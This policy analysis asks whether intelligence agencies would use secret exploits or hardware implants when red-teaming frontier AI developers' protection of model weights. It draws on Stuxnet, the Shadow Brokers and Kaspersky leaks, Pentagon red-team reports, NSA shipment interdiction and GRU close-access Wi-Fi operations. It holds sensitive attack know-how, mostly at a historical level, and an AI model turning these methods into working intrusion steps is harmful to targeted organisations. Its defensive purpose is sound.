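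### What a test would add

A test most directly raises the risk of discovery on a target, because it gives the agency one more watchful target. The developer's promise of secrecy would help, but it wouldn't be enough. Regin reached Symantec because a customer sent in a file, and an early version of Stuxnet sat in a public scanning service for years before anyone identified it. AI developers also use commercial security products, many of which automatically send suspicious files to the vendor. The developer could turn that off during the test, but doing so would disable part of the defence the agency had come to measure. The developer would also have to keep track of old backups and quarantined files long after the test.

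The discovery of a tool can do harm even if it stays secret. CyberScoop reports that a Chinese-linked group was using NSA-linked tools by March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared, and may have copied them from an attack it observed. In the same article, Major General Karl Gingrich of US Cyber Command said that "once you have used the tool, it's out there".

A test could avoid Stuxnet's worst problem, uncontrolled spread, because the agency can limit its code to a list of the developer's machines and has no reason to send copies to suppliers and partners. Containing the code would be harder if the developer has reached SL5, because its weights would then mostly sit on an isolated network, much like the one at Natanz. Stuxnet's builders relied on self-copying code to reach that kind of network. The testers might have to do the same, or ask the developer to carry the code in, which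 would skip one of the steps they wanted to test.

Refusing to test a friendly company would not prevent leaks from inside an agency. Schulte needed an administrator account at the CIA, and he would have had it whether or not the CIA had ever run such a test. A test would add only slightly to the risk of a leak. If Reuters was right about the forgotten server, the NSA lost its tools because it had moved them outside the agency for an operation, and a test would mean moving some of them outside again. The agency could limit the loss by putting only the tools for that test on the server. It would also have to write up what it did, and each copy of the write-up could be leaked.

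Axelrod and Iliev's model gives only weak support to the argument that an agency should use its tools more freely if a leaker may give them all away anyway. In the first case of the worked example, the threshold for using the tool was 0.52. Adding a separate 5% chance each year that somebody leaks the agency's whole stock lowers the threshold to about 0.44, so the agency should still refuse a test worth 0.2. It should accept only if it puts the chance of a leak above about 37% a year, and at that level of risk, preventing leaks would be more urgent than testing AI companies.

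A test adds to the risk from reused code only if the agency uses implants or servers from its other operations. Symantec linked Duqu to Stuxnet without knowing who had built either, but a developer would know from the start that the code was the agency's.

### Did the agencies recover?

Good testimony indicates that exposure did lasting harm. In a 2017 New York Times investigation, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*, current and former officials described the Shadow Brokers' disclosures as catastrophic for the NSA. The article also quotes a former member of Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA's main hacking unit, who thought the Shadow Brokers understood the unit's operations better than most of his colleagues had. Old code also persists. Amir (2026), in *How the mighty have fallen*, reported that somebody posted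 a reconstruction of Stuxnet's source code on the software-sharing site GitHub in September 2026.

There is also evidence that the owners carried on after exposure. Stuxnet had been public for more than a year when Duqu turned up, and Duqu's files seem to date from after the last known Stuxnet file. Duqu's developers built one file on 17 October 2011, three days after the Budapest laboratory had alerted Symantec (Symantec (2011)), and another in February 2012. Symantec's later slides on the case read "Attackers have not gone away". If the developers had also written Stuxnet, they kept using closely related code even though any security firm could now study the original, perhaps because starting again would have cost too much.

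The NSA kept using EternalBlue through several serious security breaches. In July 2026 it restored the name TAO to its main hacking unit as part of a reorganisation, according to the Russian news report *От создателей Stuxnet и WannaCry. АНБ возродило легендарное хакерское подразделение TAO* (Antipov, 2026). This shows that the unit still exists and that the agency is proud of it, but little about how much of its old access the NSA has regained.

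Neither the evidence of catastrophe nor the evidence of recovery is very strong. The officials who spoke of catastrophe couldn't say in public which operations had ended, and prosecutors who want a long sentence have an incentive to stress the damage. The evidence of recovery comes largely from tools that outsiders caught, which is weak evidence that a secret service was succeeding. Both readings could still be true, because an agency can replace its exploits without regaining the access it lost.

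The harm from a leak also depends on how much it exposes. The Shadow Brokers and Schulte each exposed a large collection of tools at once, and the strongest claims of lasting harm concern those two leaks. A test that used one exploit, with an implant and servers built only for that test, would put much less at risk. Duqu's developers lost more than that and continued their work.

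## What do government red teams use in practice?

The American government has run authorized attacks on its own networks since at least 1997. Its published accounts of those tests are the closest evidence on what its testers would use against an AI developer. The comparison isn't exact, because the Pentagon owns most of the networks it tests and can give orders to the people who run them, which should make a secret tool easier to protect there than at a private company. If testers don't use their best tools even on military networks, they probably wouldn't use them against a developer either.

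### Eligible Receiver 97

In June 1997 an NSA red team spent four days attacking the Department of Defense in an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. The team played North Korea, Iran and Cuba trying to make the US government change its policies. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018), which draws on declassified records and a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan, describes three parts of the exercise. The team only simulated attacks on power grids and emergency phone lines in eight cities, but it broke into real military networks, starting with US Pacific Command. Role players acted out physical attacks, including the hijacking of a ship.

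The team used "off the shelf" equipment and software that anyone could get from the internet. According to Security Magazine's *Four Days in June*, the rules allowed no classified zero-day code. The team still gained full administrative control of more than 35 government networks, where it came across foreign spies. SC Magazine, citing Kaplan's book, reports that many of the systems had very simple passwords or needed no login.

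The planners may have ruled out secret code to avoid exposing it, or because public tools would make the result more alarming, since any hostile country could get them too. Richard Marshall, then the NSA director's senior lawyer, told Security Magazine that he had to reassure the Attorney General and the top lawyers of the NSA and the Pentagon about several risks, including that the exercise might disclose "sources and methods". His account is the clearest public sign that worry about secrecy shaped a government test, but he didn't say that anybody had asked to use a secret exploit and been refused.

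Keith Abernethy, who ran the team's targeting, later said that "we only played about 30% of what we could have". Martelle doesn't say what the other 70% was. It could have been secret NSA capabilities, but it could equally have been more attacks with the same free software, or destructive steps that the rules forbade.

The exercise lost very little by leaving out the secret tools, because a network that can be breached with free software would also have been breached with a secret exploit. The planners also kept the exercise quiet. Marshall recalls that the NSA's own security staff questioned him as a possible spy because he was behaving suspiciously.

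### Simple tools against weapon systems

Simple tools still worked well two decades later. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed tests the Pentagon ran on selected weapon systems between 2012 and 2017. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* describes a two-person team that broke into one system in an hour and controlled all of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several teams looked up default passwords online, and one team displayed a message on operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. GAO classed the teams' tools and techniques as "nascent to moderate".

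The testers had little reason to use better methods. In one case, the weapon's managers had fixed only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and the new team took control through flaws that assessment had already identified. Another team deliberately made its activity easy to detect and still went unnoticed.

A Pentagon test official told GAO that the time testers take to break in is not a useful measure of security, because a determined attacker can spend months or years on a target. GAO reported these times only to show how easily the testers got in. The official's point also limits what the tests can show, since most lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The tests GAO reviewed generally left out industrial control systems and did not cover counterfeit parts. One team was not allowed to attack a contractor's corporate network. Another couldn't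 attack through classified networks "due to security concerns", which restricted its route but not necessarily its tools.

Some of the weapons' managers had the opposite complaint, that testers got more information and access than a real attacker would have. Test organisations and NSA officials replied that real attackers don't face the same limits on time and money, so the extra help makes the test more like an attack by a moderate or advanced threat. The Pentagon therefore already uses a mild form of white card to make up for what its testers lack.

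### The gap between testers and states

The Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether weapons and networks work under realistic conditions. Its annual reports grade simulated attackers roughly as nascent, limited, moderate or advanced. The *Cybersecurity* chapter of the fiscal 2016 report noted that some networks had for the first time held off red teams imitating limited attackers. Teams imitating moderate or weaker attackers still routinely got into Pentagon networks and stayed there undetected.

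Two years later the Army's main red team was taking longer to reach its objectives. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* for fiscal 2018 attributed this partly to better defences and partly to the team's lack of time to prepare the attacks a real opponent would use. The team had performed more than 200 tests and other events that year, or about four a week. DOT&E didn't say how much each cause contributed, and the two are hard to separate when they occur together. It warned that without a fully representative threat in tests, commanders might have "a false sense of confidence".

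DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* for fiscal 2019 repeated the warning and called the gap "widening". The NSA certifies the Pentagon's red teams, most of which belong to the armed services. Several imitated foreign malware and methods well, but most worked at the moderate level or below, and none could routinely work at the level of an advanced state. Some were still certified after losing so much expertise that DOT&E could no longer use them effectively. An AI developer would therefore learn little about a red team's skill from its NSA certification.

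Defenders have since improved. In fiscal 2023, most of the commands and services that DOT&E assessed had effective outer defences, and defenders more often stopped the red team before it reached its objectives. Once inside, the teams generally succeeded, according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*. The red teams had also lost many of their experienced operators, and DOT&E expected them to take many years to recover.

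Red teams can do a lot without exploits, however. An analysis of four years of exercises, which DOT&E cited in 2018, found that red teams preferred stolen credentials to software flaws. A login that looks legitimate is less likely to set off an alarm than a hacking tool, and real attackers like stolen credentials for the same reason. A team without zero-days may therefore be fairly realistic against an organisation that is careless with passwords, but it would be much less realistic against a developer that has fixed its login systems and put its weights on an isolated network.

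### More time and better specialists

DOT&E set up two kinds of team to narrow the gap. The first stays on a network for much longer than the usual one or two weeks, so it can look around quietly and move slowly, as a foreign intelligence service would. DOT&E reported in 2016 that long operations in the Pacific and Northern Commands, the first to agree to them, had found serious flaws that more than a decade of short exercises had missed. This suggests that extra time alone helps testers a lot, though we don't know whether these teams also had better tools.

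Long operations are hard to staff. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* for fiscal 2021 says those at six commands were "more 'part-time' than persistent". By 2023 three certified teams were taking part, and they handed the access they gained to the teams that attacked during exercises. Nevo's quarterly tests of AI developers could work the same way, with one team staying on the network all year and passing its access to the attackers in each test.

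The second kind of team lends specialists to ordinary red teams. In DOT&E's original plan, people who develop advanced cyber capabilities would help to plan and carry out the long operations. This is probably the nearest public precedent for what an AI developer would want. DOT&E doesn't say whether those specialists used exploits that were also in use abroad. Its later chapters mention new tools that the specialists developed, which may avoid the risk of exposing those exploits. If a tool is written only for red teams, no foreign operation depends on it, so losing it would do little harm beyond the need to replace it. But if it relied on the same flaw as an operational tool, its exposure could reveal that flaw.

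These assessments cost little compared with a state attack. In fiscal 2020, an assessment during a large exercise generally cost $400,000 to $800,000, including the red team, intelligence support and analysis, while the exercise typically cost $8 million to $18 million (DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* for that year). The cost of each assessment was about the budget RAND assigns to a criminal syndicate for one attack. The comparison is loose, because a team with existing tools doesn't pay for them again. But a test of this size would fall far short of OC5 even if the NSA lent the team all its capabilities.

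### What the rules forbid

Commanders also limit what red teams may do, because a realistic attack could spoil the rest of an expensive exercise. DOT&E has repeatedly complained about this. In 2016 it suggested that cyber ranges, which are isolated practice networks, might be the only acceptable place for a full attack of the kind an advanced state could carry out. It cited the risk to military operations and did not mention the risk of exposing tools.

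This restriction should matter less in a test of whether somebody can steal model weights, because a thief wants to copy the weights quietly and doesn't need to shut anything down. An AI developer would still worry about interrupting a training run that costs many millions of dollars, and might put the machines running it off limits.

Restrictions from other companies are harder to get around. In 2021 the Pentagon's contracts with cloud providers did not let it independently test the providers' own infrastructure, even where it stored classified data there. Newer contracts and legislation required such tests by 2023, but DOT&E reported that limited access still prevented them. An AI developer that rents its computers may have the same trouble, because it can consent to an attack on its own staff and software but not on the cloud company's infrastructure.

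Tests with allies raise a different problem. Australia planned to include cyber activities in its 2019 Talisman Saber exercise, and DOT&E planned to assess them. But DOT&E found that year that most networks the United States shares with its allies lacked the sensors a security team would need to monitor them. An agency could use a secret tool on such a network with less fear of discovery, but it would learn little about whether good defenders could catch the tool.

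### Scarce or withheld?

A red team may use simple tools because better ones are scarce, meaning it lacks the people, money or time to build and use them, or because they are withheld, meaning another part of the government has them and won't lend them. The company under attack sees the same thing in both cases, but the remedies differ. Congress can relieve scarcity by paying for more operators and longer tests. To get a withheld tool, the team needs either an order from someone with authority over the tool's owner or protections good enough that the owner agrees to lend it.

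DOT&E's explanations mostly point to scarcity.

| Chapter | Obstacles to imitating an advanced state |
|---|---|
| DOT&E, 2016 | Experts leaving for private companies; short exercises; limits on realistic attacks |
| DOT&E, 2018 | Too little time and funding to develop tools; overworked teams; experts leaving |
| DOT&E, 2019 | Lack of expertise and resources; few exercises that allow major damage |
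| DOT&E, 2020 | Shortage of experts; planners reluctant to let attacks degrade networks |
| DOT&E, 2021 | Too little time on the network; limited toolsets; weak techniques; unrealistic rules; poor planning of whole campaigns |
| DOT&E, 2023 | Too few staff and resources; experts leaving; no pipeline for advanced tools and techniques |

The secrecy of America's own attack tools isn't listed among these obstacles, but two entries are ambiguous. The "limited toolsets" and the missing pipeline in 2023 could each be explained by a lack of funding to write tools or by the NSA's refusal to share any. The 2018 chapter supports the first explanation, since it attributes the teams' failure to develop new tools to a lack of time and funding.

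Secrecy does cause a related problem, which is that a red team may not know how foreign attackers work. This limits adversary emulation even if the team has plenty of money and good tools. In 2021 DOT&E said it had difficulty staging realistic attacks partly because of "information-sharing challenges" within the Pentagon. GAO had found that officials typically classify flaws in fielded weapons as top secret or higher, and restrict details of the threats even further. If a foreign state attacked a weapon system, the intelligence agencies wouldn't give the specifics to the officials in charge of it.

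DOT&E also tests whether American attack tools work. In 2023 it wrote that testing some of the newer ones early would require wider access to secret programmes, and that it was working on this with the office that controls such access. The testers needed special permission even to evaluate the tools, which is a much smaller request than taking them into a company's network.

I would give little weight to DOT&E's silence about withheld tools, because these chapters are public and DOT&E keeps further detail for classified reports. An official who knew that the NSA had refused to lend an exploit would probably have to leave that out. DOT&E also wants more money for red teams, which gives it a reason to stress shortages. But its evidence of scarcity is specific and consistent over seven years, and I see no good reason to doubt that scarcity explains much of the gap.

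A shortage of staff or time can also make it hard to tell whether a red team is being denied secret exploits. A team doesn't need one if it gets in with a stolen password, and it may not reach the point of needing one if it leaves after two weeks. The Pentagon could find out more by giving one team enough staff and a full year on a well-defended network. If the team got stuck at a step that only a secret exploit could solve, it would have to ask for one, and the Pentagon would learn whether the exploit's owner was willing to lend it. A developer negotiating a test can ask in advance whether the team may request tools from the NSA's operational units and who can refuse.

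## Would an agency use a secret exploit or hardware implant on a friendly firm?

If the owner of a secret exploit agrees in principle to lend it for a test, the company's consent allows precautions that no foreign target would accept, such as settling in advance who may look at the logs. The exploit could still leak through the company's logs, its security software, outside investigators, the debrief or the repair. A hardware implant carries most of the same risks and some extra ones.

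### From the logs to the security vendor

The company will record at least part of the attack, because one purpose of the test is to see whether its defenders notice. The agency could ask for all the logs afterwards, but an outside logging service may also hold copies, and the company's engineers need the logs to improve their monitoring. It would probably work better if two or three named employees went through the logs with the agency and removed whatever identifies the exploit, although the defenders on duty will have seen the alerts by then.

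Security software can send a tool outside the company before anyone has looked at it. The best-documented case began in 2014 on a home computer in or near Baltimore. Kaspersky, the Russian firm that exposed the Equation Group the following year, was already looking for the group's malware, and its antivirus program checked customers' files against descriptions of known tools. Kaspersky's *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident* describes matches with 37 different files on this computer. The user, apparently one of the malware's developers, had plugged in removable drives, and the program automatically sent the matching files to Kaspersky. One was a compressed archive, and the program uploaded all of it, including four Word documents with classification markings and what looked like source code.

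Kaspersky says that an analyst told the chief executive, who had the archive deleted, and that the company kept only the individual malware files. A former NSA analyst cited in DW's *Kaspersky denies aiding Russia* found this partly plausible, since Kaspersky wouldn't have wanted anything so "toxic" in its systems.

What happened next is disputed. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2017 that Russian hackers had stolen NSA files from a contractor's home computer after Kaspersky's software identified them. Kaspersky found no sign that the files had left its network. It pointed out that the user had also installed a pirated copy of Microsoft Office with a backdoor, which would have let other people in. Kaspersky had an obvious interest in that explanation, and its own network wasn't secure either. According to DW, the New York Times reported that Israeli officials had hacked it and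 then told the United States about the breach.

Kaspersky has acknowledged that its antivirus program took the source code (Fortune, *Kaspersky Lab Admits It Obtained a Suspected NSA Hacking Code*, 2017). An American AI developer is unlikely to use Kaspersky, which the US government has banned from federal networks, but Kaspersky says that collecting archives containing malware is standard practice in the industry. An American vendor might agree to delete a sample if the NSA asked, but the NSA would first have to tell the vendor which sample it meant.

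The case also suggests two precautions. An agency would be safer using code written only for the test, because Kaspersky recognised the files from related tools it had seen on other victims' machines. The agency should also never bring source code or documents, since antivirus software may upload whatever is in the same archive as the tools.

### Investigators and debriefs

Defenders who don't know about the test will treat it as a real break-in, and they may call in an outside firm to investigate. Such firms work for many clients, so if their investigators copy an unfamiliar implant, they will look for signs of the same attacker at other clients. The few employees who know about the test can stop the defenders from calling in a firm, but the defenders may then guess that it is a test and behave differently.

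In the debrief, the agency has to explain its attack to people who can fix the weaknesses it used. Nevo wants the government to speed up security clearances for key people in the industry so that it can share classified information with them. That would help, but the people with clearances are often not the ones who make the fixes. An engineer without a clearance who has to rebuild part of the login system will want to know why, and so will the colleague who reviews the change.

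### How much to tell the company

A company can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about, and once its engineers know, the agency no longer controls the secret. If the company learns only that somebody got in, it can't tell whether to change its operating system, its login system or its staff training. The agency could also reveal more than the fact of the break-in but less than the flaw itself.

| What the agency tells the company | What the company can do | What the agency risks |
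|---|---|---|
| That it got in | Ask for a bigger security budget | Very little |
| What it did once inside | Tighten permissions, alarms and internal barriers | Some of its working habits |
| Which component let it in | Isolate, replace or watch that component | The flaw, if someone then searches for it |
| The flaw itself | Fix it, or ask the maker to | The exploit and every operation that relies on it |

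What the agency did once inside is probably the most worthwhile of the four. If a single flaw is enough to reach the weights, the company lacks the independent layers of security that SL5 calls for, which is a bigger problem than the flaw.

Naming the component might once have been a reasonable compromise, but AI has made it much riskier. Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls and servers, along with several dozen other problems. The search took two days and about $20,000 of computing power, by Anthropic's account in Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon*. A developer with a model like that might find the agency's flaw within days once it knows which program to search.

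The AI developer's options also depend on who wrote the software. It can fix its own copy of open-source code without telling anyone, but usually only the maker can fix other software, and the agency must then decide whether to tell the maker. Sometimes the AI developer and the maker are the same company, as with Google, which owns Google DeepMind and makes the Chrome browser. Explaining a Chrome flaw to Google's security staff would mean telling the maker.

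### Implants in the hardware

The NSA's best-known way of planting hardware was to intercept shipments. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article in an internal NSA newsletter, describes how the agency did this with servers, routers and other network equipment on their way to foreign targets. Staff of its hacking unit, TAO, installed beacon implants, which would later contact the NSA's servers, then repacked the equipment and sent it on. One shipment was going to Syria's state telecoms company. After several months an implant made contact, and the NSA discovered that the country's mobile network used the same equipment. It could then collect records of who called whom and where they were.

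This programme became public in May 2014 through Glenn Greenwald's book *No Place to Hide*, which included photographs of NSA staff opening a Cisco carton (TechRadar, *Photos reveal NSA tampered with Cisco router prior to export*). The previous December, *Catalog Advertises NSA Toolbox* (Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker, 2013), in the German magazine Der Spiegel, had described a leaked NSA catalogue of such tools. One attacked Dell servers through the BIOS, the built-in software that starts a computer (SecurityWeek). Others were for equipment from Cisco, Juniper, Hewlett-Packard and Huawei (Illinois Public Media, *Report Details NSA’s Alleged High-Tech Tricks For Snaring Data*). Most of these makers are American, and AI developers buy equipment from companies like them. If an agency put such an implant in a developer's server, it would also expose a weakness in a second friendly company's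 products.

The NSA lost both secrets through leaks, but the Soviet typewriter bugs show what happens when a victim finds an implant. In 1983 a friendly government found a Soviet bug in its embassy's equipment, and NSA analysts went to examine it. They concluded that the American embassy in Moscow was probably a target as well, according to the NSA history *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012). The next year the NSA replaced the embassy's electronic equipment and flew about 11 tons of the old machines home, where some 25 people inspected and x-rayed them.

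On 23 July 1984, a technician noticed an extra coil in an electric typewriter. X-rays showed circuits hidden in a metal bar that looked solid. The device sensed magnetic changes from the typewriter's moving parts, identified each key pressed, and sent the text by radio in very short bursts. Inspectors eventually found 16 of these bugs in Moscow and Leningrad, the oldest of which had arrived in 1976.

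The bugs had lasted about eight years, partly because the Soviet operators could switch them off remotely when inspectors came. But the operators couldn't remove the bugs, and after the discovery the NSA could study them for as long as it liked. According to Maneki, its engineers identified five generations of the design and a type of memory circuit they had never seen before. They also learned how much the Soviet Union knew about American bug hunting, because the device filtered out the signals that one kind of American detector searched for. The NSA then trained inspectors from other agencies, and field searches found ten of the 16 bugs.

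Whoever kept a developer's server could learn just as much from an American implant inside it. Unlike software, which can erase itself, a chip stays in place until somebody removes it. The agency could insist on taking the whole machine after the test to stop the company from studying the implant, but the company would then learn little about how to spot the next one.

The NSA also had trouble keeping its discovery secret while it warned other people. At first a technical writer briefed senior staff one at a time in a soundproof chamber. Later, teams briefed America's allies. CBS broadcast the story eight months after the discovery. The director of the CIA was furious, but gave up looking for the leaker because too many people knew. An agency that found a serious hardware weakness at one AI developer would want to warn other developers, and might have the same trouble.

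An implant also endangers the machines that the company needs for its daily work. Altered firmware could crash a server in the middle of a training run, and an attacker who found the implant could try to use it. After the test, the company would have to trust that the agency had removed everything, or replace the machine. The agency could avoid most of these risks by using a spare machine, but it wouldn't hold the model's weights.

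Implants are also slow. The one in Syria took several months to make contact, and one of Nevo's quarterly exercises might be over by then. An implant on an SL5 company's isolated network couldn't contact the agency over the internet. It would need a radio and a nearby receiver, as in Moscow, so the test would also become a close-access operation.

### The case for using secret tools

The best reason to take these risks is how much is at stake at a frontier developer. The NSA has its own stake because it already uses Mythos for hacking, according to Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*. A rival that stole a model like that could use it to search for flaws, and would probably find some that the NSA relies on. The NSA may therefore lose several exploits because of a theft that it could have prevented by risking one on a test.

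An agency would also lose little by risking some exploits, because the government is about to disclose the flaws they use anyway. American agencies decide which flaws to keep secret through a review called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). The policy for that review, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosure unless there is an overriding interest in using the flaw. The only official figures so far are in the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, including ten that had come up for review in earlier years and been kept secret until then. An agency could have tried those ten on a friendly company before they were disclosed.

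Once the reviewers decide to disclose a flaw, the agency that found it has seven business days to do so, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. That is too little time for a serious test, so the agency would have to run the test before the decision or ask for more time. Delaying disclosure would leave everyone else who uses the software exposed for longer.

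Other exploits will soon lose their value because somebody else will probably find the flaw. Mythos found thousands of flaws in one month, according to the Hindustan Times. *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) argues that the United States must change how it keeps flaws for offensive operations because AI will uncover so many of them. Michael Daniel was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, so he knows the process well. If he is right about how many flaws AI will uncover, agencies will have less reason to hoard many of their exploits.

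### The case against

Frontier developers are probably still well short of SL5, and the agency doesn't need its best tools to show that. Simpler attacks will probably succeed for now, as they did against the Pentagon's networks. The secret tools become useful once a developer has fixed every weakness that simpler attacks reveal. By then the developer will also have better monitoring, so the agency is more likely to lose any tool it uses.

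A developer may learn little from even a successful exploit, because it should already assume that a state has a zero-day for its software. It would learn more from seeing what the attacker can do next.

The agency may not be free to share the exploit either. Zero Day explains that the government's review exempts flaws bought under a non-disclosure agreement and flaws that foreign agencies supply under a formal understanding. Bought exploits are otherwise good candidates for a test, but if the seller has forbidden disclosure, the agency can't tell the company how it got in.

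The officials who control these tools are also used to keeping them. Katie Moussouris, a former adviser to the government's Cyber Safety Review Board, discussed the ten reconsidered flaws with Zero Day. She thinks officials must have decided at every earlier review that the risk to the public hadn't grown enough for them to stop using the flaw. Jason Healey, a former strategist at the government's cybersecurity agency CISA, could "easily imagine" the Trump administration making secrecy the default. Neither was talking about tests of friendly companies, but if secrecy does become the default, fewer flaws will reach the point where an agency would lose almost nothing by using them in a test.

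Finally, a foreign service that is already inside the company could watch the test and copy the tools.

### Which tools would an agency use?

The arguments against using a secret tool are weaker for an exploit that will soon be worthless, if the agency delivers it with an implant and servers built only for the test, and much stronger for tools that foreign operations depend on and hardware that someone can take apart. Agencies don't publish such decisions, so the ranking below is inferred from these drawbacks and benefits. It starts with the tools an agency is most likely to use.

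| Tool | Likelihood of use | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit for a flaw the government will soon disclose | Likely | The agency loses little future use |
| Exploit for software that only this developer uses | Fairly likely | No foreign operation depends on it |
| Exploit for a flaw that others will probably find soon | Possible | Its value is falling, but it may still support live operations |
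| Hardware implant in a spare machine that the agency takes back | Unlikely | The agency can limit who examines it, but the machine holds no weights |
| Long-lived exploit for widely used software | Very unlikely | Many foreign operations may depend on it |
| Secret hardware implant in a production machine | Least likely | It endangers the company's work, and anyone who finds it can study the design |

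## Why do commercial physical tests not reproduce state close-access operations?

A developer that moves its weights to an isolated network shuts out anyone who attacks only over the internet. An intelligence service then has to get people or devices near the machines, or find an employee who will help. Companies can hire testers to break into their buildings, but a foreign service can do much more, mainly because it doesn't need permission from the people around the target.

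### A hotel car park in The Hague

In April 2018 four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, tried to get into the Wi-Fi network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW scientists were testing samples from the poisoning of the former GRU officer Sergei Skripal in England, and remote attacks on the organisation had already failed, according to The Independent.

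The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague* describes the operation in unusual detail. The men landed on 10 April with diplomatic passports, and a Russian embassy employee escorted them at the airport. On 13 April they parked a rented Citroën at a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters, with the back of the car facing the building. The boot held equipment, including an antenna hidden by a jacket, that could break into Wi-Fi networks, identify users and intercept their login details.

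Dutch military intelligence had noticed the men on 11 April and stopped them that Friday afternoon. The men had diplomatic passports, so the Dutch expelled them instead of charging them (Alliance for Securing Democracy).

The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* alleges that the GRU regularly sent a team to the target when remote hackers couldn't get passwords or when the accounts they had stolen didn't give enough access. In September 2016, two members of the team allegedly went to Lausanne, where anti-doping officials were holding a conference. They broke into a hotel's Wi-Fi and used it to reach the laptop of a senior Canadian official. Their colleagues then used the official's password to enter the network of the official's organisation in Canada. An AI developer's staff also stay in hotels, so a test limited to the developer's buildings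 would miss this kind of attack.

### The neighbours' Wi-Fi

In a later attack, the hackers did not need to travel. TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'* (2024) reports that the security firm Volexity found the attack at an organisation in Washington, DC, that worked on Ukraine. Volexity blamed the hacking group Fancy Bear, which the Dutch ministry traces to the GRU unit behind the operation in The Hague.

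The attack began shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The hackers guessed three employees' passwords. The organisation's internet services also required a second proof of identity, but its Wi-Fi accepted a password alone. To get within range, the hackers broke into other organisations in nearby buildings until they found a computer with both a cable connection and a Wi-Fi adapter. They controlled that computer over the internet and used its adapter to join the target's network.

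Volexity thought it had removed the attackers, but after a quiet month they returned through the guest Wi-Fi. The organisation believed that this network was completely separate from its internal one, but one machine was connected to both.

MITRE ATT&CK's *APT28 Nearest Neighbor Campaign* records that the hackers mostly used tools that come with Windows, although they also had a zero-day in its printing software. A good commercial team could copy most of the attack, but it would have to break into companies that hadn't hired it, which is a crime. Volexity pointed out that the method gives the attacker the benefits of close access without the risk of an officer being identified or detained (SecurityWeek). The expulsions from The Hague may have encouraged the GRU to try it, but that is a guess.

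### Embassies and leaking signals

A service can also listen from a building it controls. An embassy suits this well because the host country's police can't enter without permission, so equipment can stay there for years. The men in The Hague had train tickets to Switzerland, where they planned to attack a laboratory that worked with the OPCW. They also carried printed images of Russian diplomatic buildings in Geneva and Bern, though the Dutch ministry doesn't say what the images were for.

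Side-channel attacks, which recover data from what a machine gives off, can work even on a computer with no wireless connection. Changing currents in a cable or chip produce weak radio signals and small variations in the power supply. TEMPEST is the American government's name for this problem and for the defences against it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the firm Gladstone AI, also lists sound and vibration as ways data can leak.

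Isolating a network doesn't stop these signals. It also gives a spy more reason to go after them, since the easier remote attacks no longer work.

People disagree about whether anyone could steal model weights this way. The usual objection is that the leak is too slow. At 1,000 bytes a second, a receiver would need almost 32 years to recover one terabyte of weights. It could recover a 32-byte encryption key in a fraction of a second, but the key is useful only to a thief who can also get the encrypted weights. Harris and Harris think some states may plausibly be able to take the weights directly "under certain conditions", but they blacked out the passage that leads up to this claim, so readers can't judge it. They do say that somebody showed them how to reconstruct a small AI model's architecture from its hardware's power consumption alone. The architecture would be useful to a thief, but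 it contains far less information than the weights.

### The Iowa courthouse

A commercial physical test usually takes days, or at most a few weeks. The client lists the buildings and the permitted methods, and gives the testers a letter of authorisation to show the police. The testers pick locks, copy badges, follow employees through doors or talk their way past reception.

In 2019, Iowa's state court administration hired the security firm Coalfire Labs for a test of this kind. The rules of engagement permitted "physical attacks", including lock-picking, as long as the testers did no significant damage (*Tester la sécurité et finir menotté*). On the night of 11 September, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn found a door of the Dallas County Courthouse ajar. They closed it so that it locked, then reopened it with a flat tool. They wanted to set off the alarm and time the police response, according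 to DCOD's *Pentest en Iowa* (2026).

The deputies who came checked the letter by phone and were satisfied. Then the sheriff arrived, said the courthouse was under his jurisdiction and that he hadn't authorised a break-in, and had both testers arrested (SoylentNews, reprinting Ars Technica). They spent 20 hours in jail, and bail came to $100,000. Prosecutors charged them with burglary, later reduced the charge to trespass, and dropped the case in January 2020 (KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020)). More than six years after the arrest, the two men settled a lawsuit over it for $600,000.

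The state had not told the county about the test. State officials apologised to the county and said there had been confusion over what Coalfire was going to test, although their own document allowed lock-picking. A client can apparently sign a permission without understanding it. The case also shows that a permission letter gives little protection when somebody else has a claim to the building. The GRU officers, who had no permission, left for home the same day.

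### What money can't buy

The table compares a commercial test with a state operation on the five points where they differ most.

| | Commercial test | State operation | What would narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Days or weeks | Years if necessary, with repeated attempts | Money |
| Equipment | Mostly on general sale | Also custom-made | Money, except for secret techniques |
| Cover identities | A uniform and a story | Official passports, sometimes with diplomatic immunity | Government help |
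| Reach | Buildings on the client's list | Neighbours, landlords, couriers, homes, hotels abroad | Consent from each of them |
| Lawbreaking | Only what the client can make lawful by agreeing to it | Whatever the service is willing to risk | Nothing |

Differences in time and equipment may matter less than they seem to. The team in The Hague had been in the country only three days when it switched on its equipment. One of the men carried a Wi-Fi Pineapple, a device that commercial testers also use, and the team bought a battery charger locally. But these men were caught, and a more patient team with better equipment may have avoided detection and left no public record.

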